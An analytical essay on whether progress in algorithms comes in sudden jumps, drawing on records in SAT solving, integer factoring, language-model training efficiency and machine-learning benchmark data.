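*The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) provides a longer record of SAT solving. The researchers collected the source code of past competition winners, repaired it to run on modern systems, and tested all the solvers on identical computers. They wanted to answer a claim that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in nearly two decades. They found mostly slow yearly improvement, with a jump every three to five years. The researchers had all taken part in the competition or helped organise it, and they acknowledge that this gives them an interest in showing progress.

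The largest of these jumps came in the mid-2000s. *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023), a later talk, gives the number of problems each solver finished on several competition sets, so we can measure the jump. The table shows how early the best solver of 2005 arrived, given the average rate of progress from the 1992 winner to the best solver up to 2003. The 2011 set has 300 problems and the others have 400.

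| Problem set | 1992 winner | Best up to 2003 | Best of 2005 | Jump, linear trend | Jump, exponential trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 19 | 125 | 156 | 1.2 years | none |
| 2019 | 17 | 52 | 135 | 24 years | 7.4 years |
| 2020 | 24 | 47 | 88 | 18 years | 8.3 years |
| 2021 | 57 | 69 | 141 | 64 years | 39 years |
| 2022 | 14 | 77 | 148 | 10.4 years | 2.2 years |

The solvers and computers are the same in every row, but the size of the jump ranges from zero to 64 years. The 2021 set gives the highest figure because the 1992 winner did unusually well on it, so there seems to be almost no progress over the next eleven years.

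Even the 64-year jump may be overstated because BerkMin, the best solver of 2003 on that set, failed on 49 of the problems for reasons other than running out of time. Old programs sometimes have built-in limits that modern problems exceed. If BerkMin had solved all 49, which is an extreme assumption, the jump would shrink to about two years.

Biere and colleagues connect the jump with preprocessing, which simplifies a formula before the main search begins. Their own results suggest that preprocessing accounted for only a small part of the jump. On the 2022 set, the best solver of 2003 solved 77 problems. The 2005 version of MiniSat solved 135 without preprocessing and 148 with it. On the 2021 set, MiniSat did worse with the preprocessor than without it.

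Looking for important ideas only where the record jumps can also miss some, as the history of Grasp shows. Grasp introduced clause learning, in which a solver that reaches a contradiction adds a rule to avoid repeating the mistake. Nearly all leading solvers now do this. But on four of the five sets in the table, Grasp solved fewer problems than the 1992 winner. It was very slow to choose which variable to try next, and later solvers such as Chaff combined clause learning with much faster methods.

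### The Time Leap Challenge

The museum's tests hold hardware fixed. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider varied both hardware and software in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020). They ran three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes per problem and up to 512 megabytes of memory. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 200.

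| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| **Average of the old solvers** | **53** | **80** |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| **Average of the new solvers** | **94** | **191** |

New solvers on the old computer solved an average of 94 problems, compared with 80 for old solvers on the new computer. The two groups tie at 124 if we count every problem that at least one solver in the group solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that software has mattered at least as much as hardware.

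The gain is also hard to divide between hardware and software. On average, better hardware alone added 27 problems, better software alone added 41, and both together added 138, so about half of the gain appeared only when both improved. If we subtract hardware's effect from the total, software's share is 111 problems when we measure that effect with the old solvers, but only 41 when we measure it with the new ones.

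The faster machine helped some solvers much more than others. Twenty years of hardware progress let Grasp solve only three more problems, while siege solved 56 more. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, was the best of the six on the new computer but the worst of the modern solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware.

### SAT solvers that AI agents improved

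Since 2025, AI agents have added to the SAT record in two ways. In Yu, Liang and colleagues' *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025), agents started with five solvers from the 2024 SAT competition and repeatedly rewrote and tested their code. After 70 rounds, the agents' best solver solved 347 problems from the 2025 competition, compared with 334 for that year's winner on the same machines.

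The agents made rapid progress in the first five to ten rounds and smaller gains afterwards. They passed the 2025 winner's score on the 2024 problems at around round 50. A record that listed only published solvers would show this work as a single step, so even steady development can look sudden. The step was modest, since the agents solved 13 more problems than the winner, an increase of less than 4%.

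Yu and colleagues describe the 2025 winner as human-designed, but *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) reports that the winner's developers also used language models to optimise it. The comparison may therefore be between two amounts of AI assistance rather than between AI and human work.

Green and colleagues had agents write a new solver for each of 189 families of problems. The agents could practise on 80% of each family's problems, and the researchers tested the solvers on the rest. They compared each solver with whichever of the last four competition winners had done best on that family's practice problems. A solver's score is its average solving time, counting each unsolved problem as twice the time limit.

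The new solvers improved the score by a geometric mean factor of 12, but the gains were uneven. Solvers for 32 families improved the score more than a thousandfold, while those for 68 families did not beat the existing solver. On a log scale, those 32 families, 17% of the total, account for at least 47% of the net improvement.

The average speedup falls from 12-fold to 5-fold if we include the time to check the answers. For one family of problems, a 917-fold speedup became a slowdown, because the new solver quickly produced proofs that took very long to check. At the 2007–2011 rate of improvement in Grace's data, a fivefold gain would take about 7.5 years and a twelvefold gain about 11.5 years, so the result counts as a moderate discontinuity only if we leave out checking time. The comparison is rough, because each new solver handles only one family and the older ones have to handle all of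 them.

Green and colleagues also combined over a hundred early specialist solvers into a general one, which won the SAT track of the 2026 competition. A different solver, satsuma-iter+kissat, won the main track, solving 276 problems, according to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026).

Earlier work with language models also produced uneven gains. AutoSAT, which Sun helped develop, uses language models to rewrite a solver's rules of thumb. It beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of problems but beat Kissat, a stronger solver, on only four.

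### Records in factoring

The factoring record grew from around 20 digits in the early 1970s to over 220 by about 2010, or roughly 5.5 digits a year. Grace found this growth fairly consistent when measured over periods of a few years. But the computation used for each record also grew, by a factor of about ten thousand between 1990 and 2010. Grace could not tell how much of the progress came from hardware.

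Two major methods arrived during this time, the quadratic sieve and the number field sieve. Both collect a huge number of relations between smaller numbers and combine them to find the factors. Carl Pomerance, who invented the quadratic sieve, described their effect in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, a 1996 history that Grace drew on. The largest numbers that could be factored had about 20 digits in 1970 and 50 in 1980, and the quadratic sieve had raised the record to 116 by 1990. Progress therefore sped up from about 3 digits a year in the 1970s to nearly 7 in the 1980s.

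The number field sieve took the factoring record from the quadratic sieve in 1996 by factoring a 130-digit number. This was only one digit longer than the 1994 record, even though Pomerance estimated that the new method needed about 15% of the time the quadratic sieve would have taken.

The standard estimates of the work needed to factor a number *N* help explain why:

$$\text{quadratic sieve: } e^{\sqrt{\ln N \,\ln\ln N}} \qquad\quad \text{number field sieve: } e^{1.92\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}}$$

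These formulas leave out factors that matter in practice, so they give only a rough estimate of the work required. By that estimate, the two methods are within about 30% of each other at 130 digits, but at 250 digits the number field sieve needs roughly 1/270 as much work. A method that scales better tends to overtake the old one near the size where both need the same amount of work, so its advantage is small at first and grows as people attempt larger numbers. The record can therefore stay smooth even though the idea behind it was new.

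New factoring records later came more slowly. In February 2020, a team factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number, with the number field sieve. According to *RSA-250 Factored*, this took about 2,700 core-years, or 2,700 years on one processor core. The next record came more than six years later, when Eric Lu factored the 260-digit RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. Gudipati (2026) gives this date in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, an entry on one of RSA-260's prime factors. Lu works at the AI company Cognition and used AI agents and GPUs, according to kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*.

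Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis broke the record again by factoring RSA-896, which has 896 bits, or 270 digits. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) credits Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with helping. The computation ran on idle GPUs, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

RSA-896 raised the record by ten digits in 16 days, a fairly small jump when measured in years of progress. At the long-run rate of 5.5 digits a year, it was less than two years early. At the slower rate between RSA-250 and RSA-260, about 1.5 digits a year, it was 6.5 years early. Both figures are below the ten-year threshold. From February 2020 to September 2026, the record rose by only about 3 digits a year, well below the earlier trend.

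By the formula above, RSA-896 takes about 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260 and 6.6 times as much as RSA-250. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a site that monitors the record, attributes the 2026 results to moving the number field sieve onto GPUs, which it describes as faster engineering rather than new mathematics. On 1 December 2026, RSA-896 was still the public record. The site estimates that RSA-2048, a standard size for encryption today, is about 35 billion times harder.

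### Physics simulations

Grace's evidence on physics is more limited. The main source is a graph of fusion simulations from *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation*, a 2004 report for the US Department of Energy. The graph shows effective speed, which counts gains from better methods as if they came from faster computers. Effective speed grew exponentially, and software contributed about as much as hardware.

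The report was meant to encourage support for such simulations, and Grace thinks its authors probably chose examples that showed progress. An equal split between hardware and software therefore probably overstates software's contribution, and we shouldn't assume it holds for physics simulations in general.

The same report gives a very different split for simulations of magnetic materials. Between 1970 and 1995, faster computers sped them up about a thousandfold, and better methods sped them up a further ten-million-fold, which is 70% of the total progress on a log scale. These totals don't show whether progress was smooth, because a ten-million-fold gain over 25 years could come from methods becoming 91% faster every year or from a few very large jumps. Grace considered the evidence on jumps in physics simulations ambiguous.

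### A survey of 113 kinds of algorithm

A few hand-picked cases can't show what is typical. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, surveyed algorithms much more broadly, using 57 textbooks and over 1,137 research papers. They grouped the algorithms into 113 families, each of which solves one problem, such as sorting a list. About half of the families had improved little or not at all since their first algorithm, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year.

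The share of families that had improved faster than computer chips rose with the size of the problem. It was 18% for inputs of a thousand items, 30% for a million and 43% for a billion.

Sherry and Thompson describe algorithmic progress as large but infrequent steps, whereas hardware improves smoothly. On average, an algorithm family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. This is weaker evidence that algorithms progress by jumps than it seems, because the average depends partly on how they counted. They included an improvement only if it slowed the worst-case growth in the number of operations as the input gets larger. This excludes better engineering and rules of thumb that help on typical problems, which produced much of the progress in SAT solvers.

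The size of a step also depends on the size of the input. Suppose a new method reduces the number of operations from *n*² to *n* log₂ *n*. With a thousand items, it is about 100 times faster, equivalent to about 13 years of hardware progress if computers double in speed every two years. With a million items, it is about 50,000 times faster, equivalent to about 31 years.

Their survey does not estimate what share of practical progress comes from jumps. A commenter in an online forum debate guessed that, for problems people care about, jumps account for about 10% of progress on a logarithmic scale and fairly smooth improvement accounts for the rest. The commenter was thinking of areas such as optimisation and graph algorithms, cited no data and admitted limited knowledge of the field.

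The guess is close to the 14% average share of progress that AI Impacts found for large robust discontinuities, although the two figures define a jump differently. The SAT winners provide a rough test. If we treat the step from the best solver of 2003 to the best of 2005 as one big jump, it accounts for 9% of the progress since 1992 on the 2011 problems and 44% on the 2021 problems, measured by the logarithm of the number of problems solved.

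## How few methods explain the gains in training language models

Some methods for training language models help more as training compute grows, just as a better sorting method helps more with a million items than with a thousand. We can therefore write the compute-equivalent gain as a function, *f(C)*. If the old method reaches some level of performance with compute *C*, the new method reaches it with *C/f(C)*. For example, if the old method needs 1,000 units and the new one needs 250, then *f*(1,000) = 4. The gain might be 4 at every scale, or 4 for a small model and 400 for a large one. In the second case, we can't say how much better the new method is without naming a scale.

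### An estimated 22,000-fold gain

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of progress in training methods. The researchers collected data on 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, including how well each model predicted text, how many parameters (adjustable values) it had, how much text it was trained on and when it came out. They fitted a formula in which each parameter and each word of training text becomes exponentially more useful over time. They estimate that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

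Extending a rate of about this size from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain, though later papers often date the gain from 2012. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and note that their data show no gain as large as 10,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so they attribute more of the improvement to compute than to better methods.

A formula that assumes smooth yearly progress can't reveal a jump. Allowing the rate to change once made a pronounced difference only when the change came at the start of 2017, the year researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. Some versions of the formula in which the benefit of extra scale changed over time fitted the data nearly as well as the main one. The historical data are therefore compatible both with a steady stream of improvements and with a few methods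 that increased the benefit of scaling.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone accounted for a 7.2-fold gain, or about 20% of the total on a log scale. But they assumed that it lowers a model's avoidable error by the same percentage at every scale, so their estimate allows for little growth in its advantage as scale increases.

### Most changes add little

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They started with ablations, in which a researcher replaces one part of a system with an alternative and measures how much worse it gets. Here are the main results for a transformer with 3.6 million parameters:

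| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a method of adjusting parameters | SGD, a simpler method | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Any common schedule for the learning rate | Any other | under 1.05 |

Multiplying these gains overestimates their combined effect. A modern transformer differs from a 2017-style one in four of the tested components. Multiplying their separate gains predicts a 3.55-fold gain in efficiency, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would do worse there than in a Model T because the parts around it don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

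Switching from an LSTM to a modern transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain at this small scale, compared with 21.7-fold if the gains from the separate changes had multiplied. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text in order and carries a running memory forward, whereas a transformer can compare all the earlier words directly. Multiplying by published estimates for three improvements the experiments didn't test (twofold for a design called mixture of experts, threefold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into pieces) brings the total to about 76-fold. That leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

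### An advantage that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. No model can predict text perfectly, so they subtracted an estimated minimum loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the rest. This avoidable loss fell in proportion to $C^{-0.067}$ for the LSTM and $C^{-0.093}$ for the modern transformer, where $C$ is compute. Tenfold more compute therefore reduces it by about 14% for the LSTM and 19% for the transformer.

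Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives:

$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1-0.067/0.093} \approx C^{\,0.28}$$

If the exponents were equal, the power of *C* would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale. With these exponents, every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. In the experiments, the gain grew from 7.9-fold at an easy target for the loss to 29-fold at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate it to about 77-fold at the scale of models in 2017. The 2017-style transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so the later changes barely affected how well transformers scale.

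The second change whose value depends on scale corrected earlier advice on how to divide extra compute between model size and training text. In 2020, a team led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most of it on larger models and relatively little on more text. In 2022, researchers training a model called Chinchilla found that the two should grow about equally. Switching to the Chinchilla rule saves almost nothing at $10^{18}$ operations, according to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, because the two rules roughly agree at that scale. The gain is 1.2-fold at $10^{20}$ operations, 3.7-fold at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$, their figure for 2023, and about 18-fold at $10^{24}$.

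### How two changes make up 88%

At the 2023 scale, the reconstructed total is 3,360-fold. Efficiency gains multiply, so to divide up the credit we add their logarithms:

| Change | Gain | Base-10 logarithm | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

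The logarithms of the first two changes add up to 3.12, which is 88% of the total of 3.53. The remaining factor of 2.6 is the product of 1.3 from the ablated components and 2 from mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each piece of text.

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, untested methods or errors in their exponents could explain the difference. For someone limited to $10^{16}$ operations, they estimate a total gain of about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to ten years of better hardware.

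### One switch that looks like yearly progress

Suppose that everyone switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2017 and never improved the method again, but kept training larger models. The compute used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, at this pace, the transformer's measured advantage over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year. Starting from their estimate of 77 in 2017, the record would look like this:

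| Year | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over the 2017 transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 77 | 1 |
| 2018 | 126 | 1 |
| 2019 | 205 | 1 |
| 2020 | 333 | 1 |
| 2021 | 544 | 1 |
| 2022 | 886 | 1 |
| 2023 | 1,444 | 1 |

The rise in the middle column came from one new idea and from using it at larger scale, but someone who saw only that column could easily conclude that researchers were finding useful new ideas every year. A smooth curve of algorithmic progress, or a change in its slope, is therefore poor evidence that progress comes from many small inventions. For example, if OpenAI's pretraining losses are falling faster in 2026, one method that scales better could explain it, provided that compute keeps growing.

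The table also shows that the rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm, the old method used for comparison. The same models improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but do not improve relative to a transformer. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how much compute we would need today if nobody had invented the transformer, and the second measures whether methods have improved since. The problem is milder in chess, where the measured gain from software depends on whether we test at the old program's level or the new one's.

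The size of the transformer's jump in years also depends on whether the trend includes the transformer's own later growth. At a halving time of 8.4 months, a 77-fold gain equals 4.4 years of progress, too little to count as a discontinuity. But that rate may consist largely of the transformer's growing advantage, in which case it is a bad guide to progress without transformers. The other changes in the reconstruction gave a 2.6-fold gain over the six years from 2017 to 2023, or about 17% a year. At that rate, a 77-fold gain would take 27 years, which would make the transformer a clear moderate discontinuity even though these figures are rough. They compare two methods rather than two dated records, and they use a later rate in place of an earlier one.

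### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. The biggest runs used roughly $10^{17}$ operations, so reaching the 2023 scale means extending the fitted lines by a factor of about 100,000. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter by one of the people behind the 22,000-fold estimate, calls an extrapolation this long heroic. The exponents might change with scale.

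Small errors in the exponents change the total a great deal over such a large range. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the measured loss at $10^{16}$ operations fixed. The total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, but the two scale-dependent changes always made up most of it. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930-fold, about twice the current one, and put the two changes' share at 89%. I therefore trust the finding that a few changes dominate much more than the figure of 3,360.

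The choice of LSTM is another weak point, because it had a single layer and none of the improvements made since. Gundlach and colleagues tried two layers, but these performed worse at every size and scaled less well. They also tuned learning rates equally carefully for both kinds of network. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The test also used passages of only 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). Transformers tend to benefit more from long passages, so the test could have understated their advantage.

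*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared xLSTM, a modern relative of the LSTM, with standard transformers in 672 training runs, on models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformers for the same compute across the whole range. This result makes it harder to say what the transformer contributed, though it doesn't contradict the 352-fold figure, which concerns the LSTMs that people had before transformers. Researchers might have closed much of the gap by continuing to work on LSTMs, although xLSTM also borrows parts of the transformer's layout.

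### Whitfill's correction

The original 22,000-fold estimate has a separate problem. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that laboratories choose how much data and compute to use, and that this choice may depend on how good their methods are. If laboratories with better methods also use more data, a statistical fit attributes some of the methods' gains to the data and underestimates progress in methods. If they use less data because they can get good results without it, the fit overestimates progress.

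In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill thinks the error could go either way, but one comparison suggests an overestimate. The rate of progress in using data is calculated by dividing by the effect of extra data. Ho and colleagues estimated the exponent for that effect at about 0.04, while controlled experiments found about 0.37. Using the larger exponent cuts the estimated rate to about a ninth.

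The factor of nine applies to the yearly growth rate, which is an exponent. If we divide the overall rate by nine, the compute needed halves only every six years or so, and the total gain shrinks from 22,000-fold to about threefold. Dividing the total itself by nine would leave a gain of about 2,400-fold. The threefold figure seems too low, given that Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain directly on tiny models. Whitfill calls the factor a first pass and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The Epoch AI newsletter nevertheless describes the objection as potentially devastating for the original estimate.

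### Evidence from 2026

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a new experiment with one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to $10^{19}$ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain over the period, and better data a 12-fold gain. All the recipes used transformers, so the experiment is good independent support for the finding that changes to the method since the transformer have added little, at least at small scale.

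It also suggests that Gundlach and colleagues left out something important, since their main total includes nothing for data. But the two studies measure different things. Carefully chosen text may improve a model's answers to exam questions much more than its predictions of ordinary web pages. Patel and Han also think that filtering may matter less for large models, which can train on a lot of poor text without harm.

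Multiplying separate gains was misleading here too. The two gains multiply to about 44-fold, but the best estimate for changing both together was about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. That rate is much slower than the threefold a year usually attributed to Ho and colleagues.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) looks at nanochat, a small project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. The cost halved about every nine months, close to the 8.4-month halving time estimated for compute. But Byrnes roughly divides the 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 2.5 from engineering and only 5 from better learning methods. These factors are guesses, and Byrnes relies on Gundlach and colleagues for much of the background, so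 this is a plausibility check rather than independent confirmation.

Data may also explain recent progress better than scale does. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. A method that improves models only at larger scale can't easily explain that progress.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that scale matters even more than the reconstruction implies. Gundlach and colleagues credited mixture of experts with a constant twofold gain. Two other studies cited by Forethought put the gain at sevenfold with $10^{22}$ operations and 20-fold with $10^{20}$, and both found that it grows with compute. The estimates differ widely, but if the gain does grow with compute, progress since the first transformers has not been flat even when measured against an ordinary transformer.

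The best new evidence that a change of design can alter the scaling exponent comes from Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They made transformers deeper partway through training and tuned each design separately so that poor settings would not distort the comparison. The deeper models' advantage over a standard transformer grew from 1.55-fold at $10^{20}$ operations to 1.8-fold at $1.2 \times 10^{21}$. To check their fitted curve, they trained a model with 7.4 billion parameters using eight times the largest compute in the fit, and its loss matched their prediction. They project an advantage of only 2.7-fold at $10^{25}$ operations, so this method scales better than the standard transformer but is a much smaller change than the move from LSTMs.

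## Counts over thousands of benchmarks

Chess, SAT solving and factoring have unusually good records, so they may not be typical of AI. A broader count needs many ordinary benchmarks. Two studies have attempted one using data from Papers With Code, a website that gathered results from machine learning papers. One found that 22% of progress curves stagnated and then rose sharply. The other concluded that only about one in fifty improvements is ten times larger than expected.

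### Papers With Code

Papers With Code started in 2018 as a community project that linked papers to their code and results, and it joined Facebook's AI division a year later. Anyone could add scores to a benchmark's table, and the site's software extracted more from published papers. Anyone could also download the whole collection, including the tables of scores.

In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) found large gaps in the collection. They picked 20 datasets at random and found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them. They read 365 of the citing papers, and 14 of these contained a result that set a record at the time. At that rate, the 7,595 papers should include about 291 that set records. Papers With Code had 95, or about a third. Because 14 is a small number to extrapolate from, the true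 coverage could be anywhere between about 20% and 54% from sampling error alone.

Missing records make steps look bigger. Suppose a record rises from 70 to 72, 74 and 76 in successive years, but the collection includes only 70 and 76. Three gains of 2 points then look like one gain of 6. Measuring steps in years and subtracting the elapsed time would correct for this, but neither study does that, so missing records can affect both.

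Papers with Code shut down in July 2025, according to Coursera. López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*, list historical benchmark tables among the losses and say nobody can fully recover them. The loss seems smaller for anyone counting jumps, because Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, still offers a copy of the evaluation tables in its *paperswithcode Archive*. The archive also includes 576,000 paper entries and 300,000 links to code, but it has no records set after the site closed.

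### Sorting 1,079 curves by shape

Ott and colleagues took 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from the collection. Only 1,935 of them (51%) had results at three or more dates, the minimum needed to measure the size of a jump in years.

The analysis of curve shapes included only records with at least five entries over at least a year. This left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, about a sixth of the original benchmarks. Some benchmarks have several curves because they use several metrics, and curves for the same systems on the same test are hardly independent.

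| Shape | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early growth, then flat | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

To compare the curves, Ott and colleagues filled in a value for every day by carrying the latest record forward. They rescaled each curve to start at 0 and end at 1, then stretched or squeezed it to a common length. They grouped the curves using a self-organising map, a simple kind of neural network. It starts with random template curves, repeatedly picks one of the real curves, and moves the most similar template a little towards it. After 50,000 rounds, each real curve belongs to the group of its nearest template.

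This procedure assigns every curve to a group, even one that falls between two shapes, and sets no minimum size for a burst. A record in the steady group can also contain a jump. Ott and colleagues use ImageNet as their example of steady growth, yet AlexNet came three to six years early on that benchmark.

The rescaling also removes both the size of the gains and the calendar. Here are two invented records that become identical:

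| Share of time passed | Record A, over 12 months | Record B, over 12 years | Both, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0 | 10 | 0 |
| 25% | 90.1 | 11 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 90.2 | 12 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 90.3 | 13 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 91.0 | 20 | 1 |

Record A had been rising by 0.4 points a year, so its last gain of 0.7 points came a year and a half early. Record B had been rising by a third of a point a year, so its last gain of 7 points came 18 years early. Only Record B has a moderate discontinuity, but the map cannot show this difference.

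The two jumps do have the same relative size. Each equals twice the length of the trend before it, about the same ratio as the superconductor jump of 1987. We can therefore use the shape of a curve to judge how surprising a burst was for a record of that length, which is useful when records are short, but we can't use it to work out how many years early the result came.

### Why short records contain large steps

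Ott and colleagues also measured individual steps. They define the relative improvement of a new record as its gain divided by the total gain from the first result to the last:

$$r_i = \frac{R_i - R_{i-1}}{M - A}$$

Here *R* is a record's score, *A* is the first score and *M* is the last and best score. If accuracy rises from 60% to 62%, 65% and 70%, the total gain is 10 points, and the three steps have relative improvements of 20%, 30% and 50%.

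The steps always add up to 100%, so a record with few steps must have large ones. A record with two results has a single step of 100%. With three results, at least one step must be 50% or more. The last column of the table shows how large the biggest step would be on average if we split the total gain at random.

| Results in the record | Smallest that the largest step can be | Average largest step, random cuts |
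|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 25% | 52% |
| 10 | 11% | 31% |
| 14 | 8% | 24% |

A step that makes up half of all progress is therefore ordinary in a record with five results. Ott and colleagues explain the formula using a test in which systems answer questions about pictures, with five results over a year and a half.

The same problem affects the sorting by shape, because each step's height on a rescaled curve is its relative improvement. If the cuts were random, one in eight records with five results would end with a step larger than all its earlier steps combined. Some of the 241 bursts could easily be due to chance, and a fair test would compare the 22% with the share that random cuts produce.

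A step's relative improvement also changes when later results come in. In the example above, the step from 65% to 70% was half of all progress. If the next system scores 90%, the total gain becomes 30 points and the same step is only 17% of it. By contrast, the size of a discontinuity measured in years depends only on the results before it.

This makes one of the study's historical findings hard to interpret. Relative improvements in language processing were modest until 2018, then large ones clustered around 2018 and 2019. Ott and colleagues suggest that language systems may have improved suddenly while their benchmarks still had room for higher scores. That is plausible, since transformers spread in those years. But researchers also created many new language benchmarks in 2018 and 2019. These would have had only short records by the end of the data, and short records contain large steps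 whether or not systems improved suddenly.

Ott and colleagues conclude that benchmark progress is rather unpredictable and prone to unexpected bursts. Their maps support the claim that progress curves come in many shapes, but are much weaker evidence of how often AI itself improves suddenly, especially since a flat stretch may only mean that few people were working on a benchmark.

### A regression on improvements

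In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) first studied speedrunning, the hobby of finishing video games as fast as possible. A public website lists speedrunning world records, so the data are much better than for AI benchmarks. Across 25 categories with 1,731 records in total, they found that improvements shrink in a regular way as records accumulate. They then fitted a similar pattern to AI benchmarks.

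Their data, collected from Papers With Code in November 2021, contain 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks, an average of 3.6 per benchmark and a maximum of 13. They used only metrics with a fixed range, such as accuracy, and converted every score to an error rate. The paper says that they included benchmarks with "eight or more records", which perhaps counts all results on a benchmark, including those that set no record. It can't mean eight successive bests, because those make seven improvements, and 435 such benchmarks would have at least 3,045, about twice as many as the data contain.

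The regression used a smaller set, the 254 benchmarks with at least four successive bests. Erdil and Sevilla held back the last improvement on each one for testing, which left 967 improvements to fit. These benchmarks therefore had 1,221 improvements in total, so the other 181 must have had the remaining 331, or fewer than two each on average. These figures are consistent with a collection that had no eight-record minimum.

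They measure an improvement as the fall in the log odds of an error. If *e* is the error rate and *t* is the number of the improvement, their model is:

$$\ln\left(\ln\frac{e_t}{1-e_t} - \ln\frac{e_{t+1}}{1-e_{t+1}}\right) = \alpha + \beta \ln t + \varepsilon$$

The large bracket contains the size of the improvement. The constant α, which varies between benchmarks, sets the size of the first improvement. The exponent β describes how quickly later ones shrink, and ε is the unexplained part. The estimate of β is −0.57, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to −0.46, so a typical improvement gets about a third smaller each time *t* doubles.

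The next table applies the fitted values to an invented benchmark with an error rate of 20%:

| Improvement | Typical gain in log odds | Error rate after a typical gain | Error rate after ten times that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.21 | 16.8% | 2.9% |
| 4th | 0.10 | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| 12th | 0.05 | 19.2% | 13.0% |

A gain ten times the expected size would be spectacular at the start of a record, but by the twelfth improvement it means cutting the error rate from 20% to 13%, which many people would consider good progress for a year.

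### Where "one in fifty" comes from

Actual improvements vary widely around the size the model predicts. The standard deviation of ε is about 1 on a natural log scale, so about 95% of improvements should fall between a seventh and seven times that size, and slightly more than 2% should be more than 7.4 times that size. When Erdil and Sevilla checked the data, roughly 2% of the model's errors were that large.

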